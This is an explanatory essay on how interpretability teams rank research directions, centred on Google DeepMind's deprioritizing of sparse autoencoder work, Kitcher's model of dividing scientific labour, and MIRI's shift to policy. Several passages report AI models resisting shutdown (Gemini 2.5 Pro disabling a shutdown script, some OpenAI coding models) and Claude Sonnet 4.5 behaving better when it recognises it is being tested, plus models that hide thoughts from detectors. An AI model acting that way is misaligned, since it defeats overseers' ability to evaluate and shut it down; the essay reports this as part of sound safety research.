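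One example suggests that a great deal of work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had produced little. Researchers at Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising when they were testing it. The best method was a steering direction that they computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. Google DeepMind's team would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier. But this is one task, and it is evidence only about what past work achieved, so the next researcher to work on SAEs might add more or less than that.

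If many researchers had independently judged SAEs promising, their number would be some evidence in the method's favour. agarriga instead attributes much of its popularity to Nanda's charisma and to the many excitable young people Nanda was mentoring. If that is right, the method's popularity is weaker evidence of its merits, and the charge of over-investment becomes more plausible. The same influence could then also lead too many researchers to stop working on SAEs.

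The team expressed little certainty about crowding. In March it speculated that the field was over-invested. In December it considered a related objection, that perhaps not so many people were really trying to reverse-engineer models completely, and replied, "we find it pretty hard to tell".

### Paying for the training

The staffing example leaves out the cost of training SAEs before anyone can use them. Smith and colleagues called this a "major up front cost" and suggested that it might be worth accepting somewhat worse SAEs if they were much cheaper to train.

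Suppose that training a set of SAEs costs as much as 100 days of a researcher's time, and that each use then saves two days compared with the next-best method. (These numbers are invented too.) If $F$ is the cost of training, $s$ the saving per use and $N$ the number of uses, training pays off when

$$N s > F,$$

which here means more than 50 uses. A team with ten uses for the SAEs would lose 80 days by training them, but a field with 200 uses would gain 300. Once somebody has trained and published them, the 100 days are gone whatever anyone does next, and using the SAEs makes sense to anyone who saves two days. A method can therefore be a bad investment for a team that must build it and a good choice for a student who can download it.

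Nanda has also worked on reducing training time. AI Forensics' *SAEs*, a page of research summaries, describes ITDA, a method that Patrick Leask, Noura Al Moubayed and Nanda presented at ICML in 2025. ITDA breaks down activations as SAEs do, but trains 100 times faster. With the invented numbers, a hundredfold cut in training time would make the training worthwhile after one use, if the results were just as useful.

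### Gemma Scope 2

In the same month it explained why it had deprioritized SAE research, the team published a very large set of SAEs. Gemma Scope 2 covers all five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind reported on 19 December 2025 that producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters in total. The original Gemma Scope needed about a fifth as much storage. The company knew of no larger open-source release of interpretability tools by an AI lab.

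The release has SAEs for every layer of the basic and chat versions of each model. It also has transcoders, which learn to imitate what one part of a layer computes, whereas an SAE only copies the activations at one point. Other tools in the set follow concepts across several layers, which takes a lot of computation. In a straightforward design, the computation grows with the square of the number of layers, and the team had to use special software to make it grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead.

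Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team's forum post about the release, restates the decision from March. "Although we've deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", the team wrote, it still hoped that these would be useful to the community. The company's web page doesn't mention the deprioritization. It compares the tools to a microscope and says the company hopes researchers will use them to audit AI agents and to develop defences against jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy. The two also differ in tone on small points, such as the Matryoshka training technique, which the company's page says "resolves certain flaws" in the earlier release and the forum post says helps reduce feature absorption.

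The technical paper gives more specific reasons. Its six authors had all signed the March announcement. They were responding to "a surge of recent work using SAEs", much of it on how models carry out multi-step computations. Research based on the first release had also encouraged them. Google DeepMind's researchers also wrote that their views had changed over the past year. They were interested in using SAEs for real tasks, such as debugging strange behaviour in models, but were "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures".

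A lab would be unlikely to go to this much trouble for a method it considered useless, so the release is good evidence against reading the March decision as a judgment that SAEs are useless. But it isn't evidence that SAEs beat simpler methods. The paper includes among its open problems for other researchers whether anyone can find practical tasks for comparing SAEs with simple baselines, and how well SAEs would do on them.

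The release also doesn't show that the team had changed its mind about how to spend its time. Opportunity cost depends on what is scarce, and Google has a great deal of storage and computing power, but the team has few researchers. According to the paper, Callum McDougall did most of the project, using training software and designs that colleagues had mostly built for the first release. So a release involving 110 petabytes of data may have taken less researcher time than having a few people spend a year on better SAEs. Comparative advantage could also favor the release, since few university groups could afford to make one like it but many can do research with it. The team didn't give this as its reason, and other motives are possible, such as publicity for the company's open models.

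The project included some research on SAEs, so deprioritizing them evidently did not rule out work on improving the tools. The team added a penalty that can eliminate latents active more than 10% of the time, and found a way to build the multi-layer tools from finished single-layer ones without including the same concept several times. These improvements were for a release meant for people who would use the tools.

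Outside researchers have since used the result. For example, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) relies on Gemma Scope 2 to study what happens inside a model when developers train it further on example answers. The researchers didn't have to train a set of SAEs for every Gemma 3 model first.

### The team's position in 2026

The team doesn't appear to have publicly revised its position on SAE research in 2026. The closest thing to an update is *Neel Nanda*, a profile that the mentoring programme MATS published for its Winter 2027 cohort. It describes Nanda as doing less basic science and more work on monitoring and on the high-level workings of models. That fits the March 2025 decision, but the profile describes only one person's interests and refers to basic science in general, not SAEs specifically.

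SAEs remained in use around the team, for example in the data-analysis work described in *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* (2025). Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring SAEs, lists a set released in May 2026 for Gemma 4, Google's next generation of open models. Decode Research, not Google DeepMind, made the set.

Anthropic's interpretability team kept publishing new work on the method itself. The June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls SAEs "a valuable tool" and presents a new variety, turn-averaged SAEs, from the company's fellowship programme. This shows that another laboratory still found such work worth some of its people's time. It isn't a claim that the new variety works well, because Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting.

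### Why some people should stay

Both laboratories can be right, and a field may even do best when some of its members work on a method that everyone considers inferior. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined chemists trying to discover the structure of an important molecule, either by studying X-ray photographs or by guessing and building models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that a chemist who uses the photographs has a better chance of success. So they all use the photographs, and they still haven't found the structure, because only the models would have worked.

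Kitcher gives each method a ceiling $p_i$, its chance of success with unlimited staff, and a rate $k$ at which more people bring it closer to that ceiling:

$$p_i(n) = p_i\,(1 - e^{-kn}).$$

To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that at most one of the two methods can succeed. With $N$ people in all, the field then has the best chance of an answer if the number on the better method is

$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}.$$

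Suppose there are 20 chemists, $k$ is 0.2, and the ceilings are 60% for the photographs and 30% for the toy models. If all 20 use the photographs, they have a 59% chance of finding the structure. The formula gives 11.7 as the best number of people to assign to the photographs. With 12 people on the photographs and eight on the toy models, the chance rises to about 79%, because the last eight were adding very little by using the photographs.

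Sometimes nobody should work on the weaker method. Kitcher's formula assigns people to it only if $\ln p_1 - \ln p_2$ is less than $kN$. With the same 20 chemists, a method with a ceiling of 1% should get nobody. The case for keeping people on the weaker method is stronger when the field is large, a few people can make quick progress, and the two methods' ceilings are not too far apart.

Kitcher adds to Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it. He argues that a scientist who wants true beliefs has a reason to work on a theory that is probably false only once other people are working on the better one. He therefore finds it incomplete to suggest that everyone should believe the better theory while some people work on the other.

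Kitcher's historical examples include continental drift and phlogiston. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical calculations seemed to show that no force could be strong enough to move continents, but the geologist Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory of continental drift, which was later accepted. By the 1790s, only a handful of chemists, including Joseph Priestley, still defended phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to release. Priestley was wrong, but Kitcher thinks it was still "no bad thing" for the field that someone gave the theory every last chance.

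If the chemists want a prize, and everyone on the winning method has an equal chance of getting it, some will choose the weaker method without being assigned to it because it is less crowded. In the example, 15 would work on the photographs and five on the toy models. That split gives the field a 76% chance of success, which is almost as high as perfect planning would achieve.

Leaving researchers to choose individually works less well when a method needs a critical mass. Kitcher considers a case in which returns grow slowly at first, rise quickly once enough people have joined, and then level off. A single person who switches to a deserted method achieves almost nothing, so nobody goes first. Kitcher suggests that the head of a laboratory move several people at once. Google DeepMind's team could do this for its new directions, and Nanda's influence reaches beyond the team, since MATS says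 he has mentored about 50 people. But when a group moves together, the method it leaves can fall below its critical mass.

Unlike real researchers, Kitcher's chemists all know how likely each method is to succeed with any number of people working on it. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised the model. Weisberg, whose project is described in the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*, prefers to picture research as exploring a landscape that scientists have to learn as they go. SAEs also fit Kitcher's model imperfectly because they aren't simply a worse way to do what probes do, and both can succeed.

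Even if most people should leave, the argument is still a reason for someone to keep working on SAEs, though not for this team to stay while dozens of researchers elsewhere, including some at Anthropic, are working on them. If most of those researchers also left, the next person to return might add a great deal.

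## How a team's goals and timescale shape its ranking

Interpretability researchers have different goals and disagree about how long they have to achieve them, whereas Kitcher's chemists all want to know the structure of the same molecule and only have to decide how to divide the work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team stated its goals and deadline and explained how these led to its choice of projects.

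The team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now looked for problems that matter for safety and tried the simplest method first, and it wanted more researchers "who share our goals" to do the same. Someone with other goals can therefore reject the recommendation without disputing the team's results.

### The argument and its premises

The team's argument depends on four beliefs:

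- The main aim of the work is to help make artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, go well.
- The work should pay off within about ten years. The team puts extra weight on the next two to five, because it thinks AGI could arrive that soon.
- Researchers easily fool themselves, so they should measure progress with proxy tasks. These are tasks that they can test on today's models, chosen because success would be a sign of progress towards the real goal.
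- People can do useful things with a model that they only partly understand.

The team labelled only two of its four premises as such, the aim and the deadline, and argued for the other two throughout the statement. If all four are true, the team shouldn't spend much time on a method whose main measured achievement is more accurate reconstruction.

In a talk the next day, Nanda described how the team picks projects. It starts with everything that might help AGI go well and keeps only the problems it thinks someone has to solve along the way. It then narrows those to problems that suit interpretability researchers, and finally to ones they can study on today's models. The team can reject a proposal to improve SAEs at any stage, even if SAEs work.

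### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the value of partial understanding

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's usual tests for misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of such behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become much better at noticing when it was being tested and then chose the most ethical action, not because it had become perfectly well behaved.

A small group led by Jack Lindsey subtracted from the model's activations a direction that represented being tested. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of the test, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The test was informative again in time to help with Anthropic's pre-release audit.

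By the team's standards, this work was a great success. It addressed a problem that future models will probably have too, it was useful immediately, and it required only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. A researcher who wants to know how a language model represents being tested would value it much less, because it explains almost nothing about that. The team classified the work as using model internals rather than as interpretability.

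The 8% may include some misbehaviour that subtracting the direction caused rather than revealed, because the direction may have contained something related to misbehaviour as well as to testing. The team raised this possibility but didn't think it had happened here. It also said that its confidence in its approach came from many projects and did not depend on this one.

In one of those projects, the researchers explained a model's behaviour without looking inside it. While solving maths problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The researchers read the reasoning it wrote out before acting and found that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow, though its behaviour looked like self-protection. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. This explanation settled the question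 about Gemini, but it may not hold for other models. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

### Changing one premise at a time

Suppose a researcher wants to understand neural networks scientifically, whether or not that helps with safety. Google DeepMind's team accepted that theories of change would then matter less, but still considered it vital to check ideas against objective tasks. The team's advice on testing would therefore still apply, though much of its advice on choosing problems would not. This researcher could reasonably keep working on SAEs, as long as the work led to predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

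The team said a longer deadline would change its ranking less. Even if AGI were 20 years away, the team would still want quick feedback, because long-term progress usually comes in shorter steps, and researchers take those steps faster when they can tell whether they are succeeding. It conceded that people who are confident of very long timelines won't share some of its urgency.

The deadline may matter more than this suggests. In an invented example, a year's work on a practical method is worth 3 units as soon as it is finished. A year's work on a theory is worth 10, but only after other people have built on it for seven more years. Neither is worth anything if it comes after the first dangerous AI system. If $q$ is the probability of having at least eight years, and there is almost certainly at least one, the theory is the better choice when

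$$10q > 3,$$

or when $q$ is above 30%. A team that puts $q$ at 20% should choose the practical method, and a team that puts it at 50% should choose the theory, although they agree completely about what each project would achieve.

Without the premise about proxy tasks, the team probably wouldn't have deprioritized SAEs when it did, because better reconstruction scores would have made 2024 look like a success. The team said it would have struggled to reach its conclusion with any confidence if it hadn't tried SAEs on practical tasks.

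Proxy tasks can mislead too. The team's example is a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly admits to lying. It could score very well on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team saw no good proxy task for some problems, such as detecting deception in future models that reason in numbers instead of words. It usually prefers to wait for better tasks. That is sensible if they become available before the danger arises, but a team can't be sure they will.

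Partial understanding is not enough to certify that a model contains no deception anywhere, because the deception could be in whatever part nobody has explained. Nanda said that interpretability had long focused on this kind of goal, and called it "pretty narrow". Someone who keeps that goal would have reason to abandon complete reverse-engineering only if it can't be done. The team did think it was far out of reach. For example, when researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts may compensate, which makes it hard to learn what the first part did.

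Marks disagreed with the team about its harmful-intent test but agreed with it on this point. Marks argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already.

The team also assumed that the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble today's models. Someone who expects a very different kind of AI has more reason to do foundational science. The team replied that such a person should be less excited about almost all experimental safety work. It added that it is hard to guess which foundational results would carry over to those systems.

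### Same evidence, opposite rankings

Many teams want several things at once and differ only in how much they want each. Suppose that a month's work on method X yields 6 units of discovery (finding problems nobody had thought of) and 2 units of detection (recognising problems that people can already name). A month on method Y yields 3 and 7. If a team gives discovery a weight of $w$ and detection the remaining $1-w$, the two methods are worth

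$$V(X) = 6w + 2(1-w), \qquad V(Y) = 3w + 7(1-w).$$

| | Discovery | Detection | Value if discovery counts 0.2 and detection 0.8 | Value if discovery counts 0.8 and detection 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method X | 6 | 2 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Method Y | 3 | 7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |

A team that cares mostly about detection should choose Y, and a team that cares mostly about discovery should choose X. The methods tie when $w$ is 0.625. Neither team has made a mistake, and further experiments on the two methods would not make the teams agree unless the results changed the yields. If the first team announced that it was deprioritizing X, the second would learn nothing new about X.

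These numbers are made up, but SAEs have a profile something like X's, since they have done better at discovery than at detecting named concepts. Marks is one of the few people who have put a number on this kind of weight. In the discussion of the March 2025 announcement, Marks estimated that perhaps only 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding problems nobody anticipated, and suspected that Nanda and a colleague put nearly all of it there.

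With a weight of 0.35 on discovery, Y would beat X by 5.6 to 3.4. But Marks thinks most of the remaining value lies in overseeing a model's thinking when nobody has data that isolates the part they are worried about, rather than in ordinary detection. For example, a model might answer with what it believes or with what it expects the person asking to believe. If those two answers are nearly always the same in the available data, a probe can't learn the difference from it.

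Marks had worked on a small version of this problem. A classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies had learned to rely on gender. Marks and colleagues used SAE latents to remove that reliance, without any labelled data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than it looked, so the general argument still held but had less evidence to support it. One respondent questioned whether the problem would come up in practice, since people who have the resources for a lot of interpretability work could also create the missing data.

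If Marks was right about the team's priorities, its decision looks odd, because a team that cares almost entirely about discovery should favour a method that is good at it. In the same discussion, the colleague explained the decision by saying it was still unclear whether SAEs suggested better hypotheses than techniques that are easier to set up or need no access to a model's internals. They therefore disagreed about how well SAEs worked for discovery, as well as how much the team valued it.

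David Bau, who leads an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University, has more varied goals. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), a NeurIPS workshop talk published as a blog post, sorts interpretability research into three kinds. Adversarial research, the closest to the Google DeepMind team's work, tries to detect when a model's output differs from what it internally represents. Empowerment research tries to teach people what AI systems have learned, so that humans keep understanding the world. Scientific research investigates what thinking is, now that there is a second example of it to take apart.

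Bau considered empowerment the most important of the three and used the talk to defend the scientific kind. In 1609, Galileo improved the spyglass with lenses of Venetian glass, and the Venetian senators doubled his salary because the instrument let them see ships hours earlier. Galileo then pointed it at the sky and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that this wasn't idle curiosity, since Galileo had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of the time. Bau agreed and revised the post. The revised story conflicts less with the team's advice, because Galileo had a question in mind that the telescope could help answer, although nobody needed the answer within ten years.

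### Disagreement about what is possible

Some people share the team's main aim but reach a different ranking because they disagree with the team about the facts. Four days after the team published its statement, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks. Gao was the first author of OpenAI's 2024 paper on SAEs for GPT-4, but was speaking personally, not for OpenAI's interpretability team.

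Gao expects full understanding to help most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example that a model is scheming or that it isn't. Gao compares this to fixing a computer program. A programmer can print a few values and guess what is wrong, or can use a debugger that shows the program's whole state, which often reveals several false assumptions at once. Gao also thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working on a new kind of model.

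Gao agreed with the team that a field needs good feedback, but would measure progress differently. One measure replaces a model's activations with ones simulated from a written explanation, and checks whether the model still performs as well. Another checks whether a proposed circuit, a small set of parts that is supposed to produce some behaviour, is necessary and sufficient for it. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these measures. Gao takes this to mean that there is plenty of progress left to measure, though it also shows how far away the goal is.

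The best evidence for Gao's optimism is that the circuits have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each containing 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour of a language model. Gao and colleagues have since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this in new models they had trained to be simple inside, and it is still a guess that the approach will extend to existing models. Gao admitted that full understanding "might not even be possible", but considered the potential benefit large enough to justify the risk.

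A commenter replied that it is almost certainly impossible. Large models contain too much detail for a person to hold in mind, and answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The commenter added that if the goal were only to produce more reliable explanations than today's, it would be hard to distinguish from the pragmatic approach.

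Another commenter defended the ambitious goal because simple methods may stop working once people rely on them. If developers keep choosing models that pass a detector, they may end up with models that hide their thoughts from it, and a deeper understanding might be harder to evade. This commenter called the existing ambitious projects promising in the sense that they could lead somewhere "given 10 years of effort, plus maybe lots of AI labour", so someone who expects to have only three years would probably not call them promising.

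Gao and Google DeepMind's team disagree about whether full understanding is achievable and whether safety requires it. Unlike a difference in priorities, this disagreement means one side is mistaken, and evidence could in principle show which. Neither side wanted everyone to adopt its approach. The team described reverse-engineering as "one bet among several" and did not want that work to stop.

### Can researchers choose by theory of change?

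Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, is an awkward example for the Google DeepMind team because the group doesn't fully follow that team's method. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not particularly helpful before that, and is wary of focusing on them too much. Lindsey's five-person group usually starts with an interesting question and tries things until it understands what is going on.

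The Sonnet work began when the team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. In another project, they spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. They eventually found a direction for that character, and then a practical test of whether strengthening the direction made the model harder to manipulate. The team thought the project might have gone nowhere if they had looked for such a test from the start.

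The Sonnet case is better evidence for simple methods and partial understanding than for letting proxy tasks guide research. The team attributed the group's success to its good taste in problems and its early access to new models and private training data, which make it likely to find something interesting wherever it looks. The team expected few readers to be in the same position, and advised readers to set a time limit before exploring and then look for a task that confirms their findings. The team itself aims for two weeks, which it called aggressive, and said the best length varies.

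Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected more generally in the comments. Ngo thought that choosing research by its theory of change, its comparative advantage or its payoff within ten years steers people away from important science, because nobody can predict how the greatest discoveries will matter. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories.

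One criticism of the ranking procedure is that it can undervalue curiosity-driven projects. Suppose that one such project in 100 is worth 1,000 units and the other 99 are worth nothing, while every practical project is worth 5. The curiosity-driven projects are worth twice as much on average. But a team that tries ten of them has a 90% chance of seeing all ten fail, and would then probably conclude that practical work is better. This objection depends entirely on the 1,000 and the one in 100, which nobody can measure. People also remember examples like Newton and Darwin because they succeeded.

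The team had anticipated part of this, and said that undirected science might produce the most important insights. They agreed that some researchers should work this way, but thought that too many already did, because it is the work they enjoy most. Another commenter was less sympathetic and pointed out that curiosity had until recently been the main force behind AI progress, and so behind the danger.

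Rohin Shah, whom the team credits with being right about many of these points well before it was, replied to Ngo that most progress in the world comes from incremental work. Ngo then explained the worry that engineering, which may reduce the risk if people get lucky, would crowd out science that would let them know in advance that a system is safe. Shah thought that engineering reduces the risk substantially on average. Both wanted to prevent a catastrophe, so they disagreed mostly about what works, as Gao and the team did.

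Ngo had also written that everyone in AI safety seemed to have given up, but later clarified that this referred mainly to other parts of the field. The team answered the same charge in its list of common objections. To the question "Aren't you just giving up?" it replied, "Maybe?" It had given up on complete reverse-engineering, but wrote "we feel great!" about its actual goal of making AGI go well. That answer is fair only if partial understanding is enough for safety. If safety requires complete understanding, the team has also given up on making AGI go well.

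Others might suspect that the team turned practical because it had to prove itself useful to Google. The team denied this and said it had a lot of autonomy to pursue long-term impact, but a company team would probably say so either way. It also replied, more persuasively, that people outside the AI companies, including Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for broadly the same approach. This shows that people can reach the conclusion without working for Google, though it doesn't reveal the team's motives.

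### MIRI moves from research to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, made a larger change than Google DeepMind's team did, though its mission stayed the same. Since about 2003 it had focused on alignment, the problem of getting smarter-than-human AI systems to pursue good outcomes. In its January strategy update, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

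MIRI gave two main reasons. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. When it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. It had also become more hopeful about politics. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had called for a worldwide moratorium in a *TIME* article that was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of three leading AI companies had signed a statement on the risk of extinction, and a US Senate forum had opened by asking each participant for their probability of doomsday.

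MIRI's hope for policy was relative, as its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says. MIRI put policy first even though, in the strategy update, it called its own policy efforts very unlikely to succeed. It wrote that "all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed".

In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that technical alignment research, its own and the field's, "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". Whether research is too slow depends on how much time there is, and the halt that MIRI wanted would give researchers more of it, so the change needn't mean that MIRI thought the research doesn't work. But two of its leaders, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, held the stronger view that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at all with their present abilities, and should first find ways to make humans more intelligent.

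In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He explained in the same sentence that he meant neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the programme to keep it as their main effort. Someone who quotes only "largely failed" presents a statement about where two people would put their effort as a finding about the research.

MIRI and Google DeepMind's team both thought AGI might be close, but they drew opposite conclusions about technical work. Google DeepMind's team thought modest technical advances could reduce the risk, so it had reason to look for advances that would help soon. MIRI thought the field was mostly avoiding the central difficulties, and saw the short timeline as a reason to try to delay AGI.

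Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the ranking in a signed footnote to the strategy update, arguing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage over the medium to long term. Thiergart wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and shift towards technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. A commenter outside MIRI disputed its pessimism about alignment. The commenter estimated that only about 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, many of them from similar starting assumptions. Physicists with a shared assumption had likewise spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein did without it. The commenter therefore considered the alignment researchers' lack of success weak evidence that the problem was too hard to solve in time.

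In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) said that it still supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". It also reported a communications team of about seven people and a separate team working on technical questions of governance.

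## How the conditions get lost when others repeat the claim

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". Nearly every word in that phrase limits the claim. Other people have since repeated it in papers, blog posts and a newsletter, and most of them dropped some of the limits or replaced a narrow word with a broad one. Some of these changes are harmless, but others turn one team's decision about one method into a company's judgement of a whole field.

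### Five ways to widen the claim

Most of the widening comes from five changes:

- The team becomes the company, although only eight people signed the post.
- "Fundamental SAE research" becomes sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in general, and then mechanistic interpretability.
- "For the moment" disappears, so a short-term decision looks permanent.
- "Deprioritize" becomes "stop" or "abandon".
- One task, detecting harmful requests, becomes "downstream tasks", or simply everything.

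A team can do less research on SAEs without doing less mechanistic interpretability, because it can move the effort to other work in the field. The second change is tempting because SAE research is part of mechanistic interpretability, so a cut to SAE research sounds like a cut to the whole field. Suppose the team had divided its time as follows (the percentages are invented).

| | Before | After |
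| --- | --- | --- |
| Research on improving SAEs | 60% | 5% |
| Using SAEs to study models | 10% | 20% |
| Other mechanistic interpretability | 30% | 75% |
| All work with SAEs | 70% | 25% |
| All mechanistic interpretability | 100% | 100% |

Here the team does less research on SAEs and less work with SAEs overall, but exactly as much mechanistic interpretability as before. Less research on SAEs doesn't always mean less work with them. If the team had cut its SAE research almost to nothing but raised its use of SAEs to 70% of its time, it would be working with them more than before. Similarly, when one team does less of something, the company as a whole may not, since it can hire people on another team to do that work.

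Extending a claim from one task to many requires evidence from the other tasks. Other researchers had supplied some, so a writer who says that SAEs lost on several tasks has fairly good evidence, but should credit those researchers as well as Google DeepMind's team.

### One article, two opening sentences

The best-documented case is *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott. The article begins with the March announcement and argues that the field deserves fewer resources. Its first sentence differs between its two versions, one in a newsletter and one on the AI Frontiers website.

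| | Newsletter | Website |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date of the announcement | "In March this year" | "In March this year" |
| Who made it | "Google DeepMind" | "Google DeepMind researchers" |
| What they were doing | "deprioritizing" | "deprioritizing" |
| Which work | "its work on mechanistic interpretability" | "work on sparse autoencoders" |
| Explanation of the work | None | "their leading approach to mechanistic interpretability" |

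Both versions are dated 15 May 2025, and the argument after the first sentence is the same in both. Neither has a note about a change, so it isn't clear which wording came first or why they differ.

The newsletter wording makes two of the five changes: it replaces the team with the company and SAEs with the whole field. The website wording makes neither change, but it leaves out "fundamental" and "for the moment". It also adds "their leading approach", which is the writers' own description and seems fair for a team that had spent most of 2024 on SAEs.

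The narrower claim comes later in the newsletter, in a paragraph that appears in both versions. There, Hendrycks and Hiscott describe SAEs as "the field that DeepMind recently deprioritized" and add that SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. A subscriber who read only the opening would have believed that Google DeepMind was turning away from interpretability.

The team had not announced a move away from interpretability. In the March post, Smith and colleagues wrote that "interpreting the concepts in LLM activations is a crucial problem", and all three directions they planned to explore instead were interpretability projects. The best evidence for the newsletter's wording comes from Arthur Conmy, one of the eight signatories, in an exchange on X that Marks copied under the post. Conmy had "more broadly updated down on interp" and was working mostly on evaluations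 and on uses of model internals that Conmy didn't count as mechanistic interpretability. This was Conmy's own choice, and Conmy presented it that way.

The newsletter sentence came closer to the truth seven months later, in December 2025, when the team announced its wider change of strategy and Google DeepMind's researchers wrote that the new scope "includes much non-mech interp work". But Hendrycks and Hiscott were reporting the March announcement, so the later change doesn't make their sentence accurate.

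The choice of wording also affects how the next sentence reads. That sentence is about an April 2025 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for more work on mechanistic interpretability. After the newsletter's opening, two leading companies seem to have reached opposite conclusions about a field. A reader of the website's opening could agree with both positions, because a team at another company has turned away from only one method in the field that Amodei praised.

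### The case that Hendrycks and Hiscott make

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument doesn't depend on the announcement. They compare AI models to the weather, living things and the mind, all of which have enormous numbers of parts that affect one another weakly. Scientists who study such systems look for patterns at a higher level. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and psychologists rarely explain what a person does neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think people who study AI should look for such patterns too.

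They also argue from size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up less than a kilobyte. If an explanation that short captured what the model does, the model wouldn't have needed to be so large. The explanation must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to leave out the rare cases, where a system is most likely to do something dangerous.

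They then review the field's record. In a 2020 study, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning, but it responded to something else on a different dataset. In 2023, a group at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that carried out one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. SAEs are the last of five techniques listed, so the case would still have four examples without them.

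Hendrycks and Hiscott want the field's funding to depend on its results, but they don't want everyone to stop working in it. For planning purposes, they would assume that the field won't succeed. They prefer representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks helped develop that approach, so he has a stake in this.

The argument about size is strong against a complete explanation of a model, but weaker against a short explanation of one behaviour, such as how a model plans a rhyme, because that doesn't have to summarise terabytes of weights. It also does little to weaken Smith and colleagues' position, since they had written that several of their goals might need only "a decent approximation" of a model's computation.

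The harmful-intent test arguably supports representation engineering, because the linear probe that beat the SAEs also relies on a pattern across many neurons, as representation engineering does. An accurate first sentence would have supported Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument at least as well as the broad one.

One reader of the newsletter replied that the two approaches may be closer than they look. The reader had studied a small Llama model trained further on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. Of 15 features specific to that training, 13 had almost no effect on the model's predictions when removed. But when the reader grouped features that tended to be active together, three of the five groups had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. If that holds up, SAEs could help find the higher-level patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend looking for.

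### Six more paraphrases

According to a post on the website Apolo, DeepMind "reduces the priority of sparse autoencoder work". The post names the right method and correctly describes the work as deprioritized rather than dropped. Its only change is to attribute the decision to the company instead of a team.

The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, has a similar short version, "DeepMind deprioritized SAE research". In a longer summary, the wiki's editors write that SAEs did worse than simple probes "on downstream tasks", but the team compared them on only one task.

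Of all these writers, Chanin describes the evidence most exactly, writing that DeepMind's report echoes earlier findings "on a safety-relevant probing task", in the singular. Chanin cites the result as part of the case for checking whether SAE benchmarks are reliable, and doesn't mention deprioritization because a paper about benchmarks doesn't need to.

Peng and colleagues cite the post as an example of the debate over whether SAEs are "a fruitful research direction". They also say that the critics' negative results apply only to tasks where researchers already know which concept they want, which is more informative than saying "downstream tasks". A reader might still think Smith and colleagues were entirely on the negative side of that debate, although they called future SAE work valuable.

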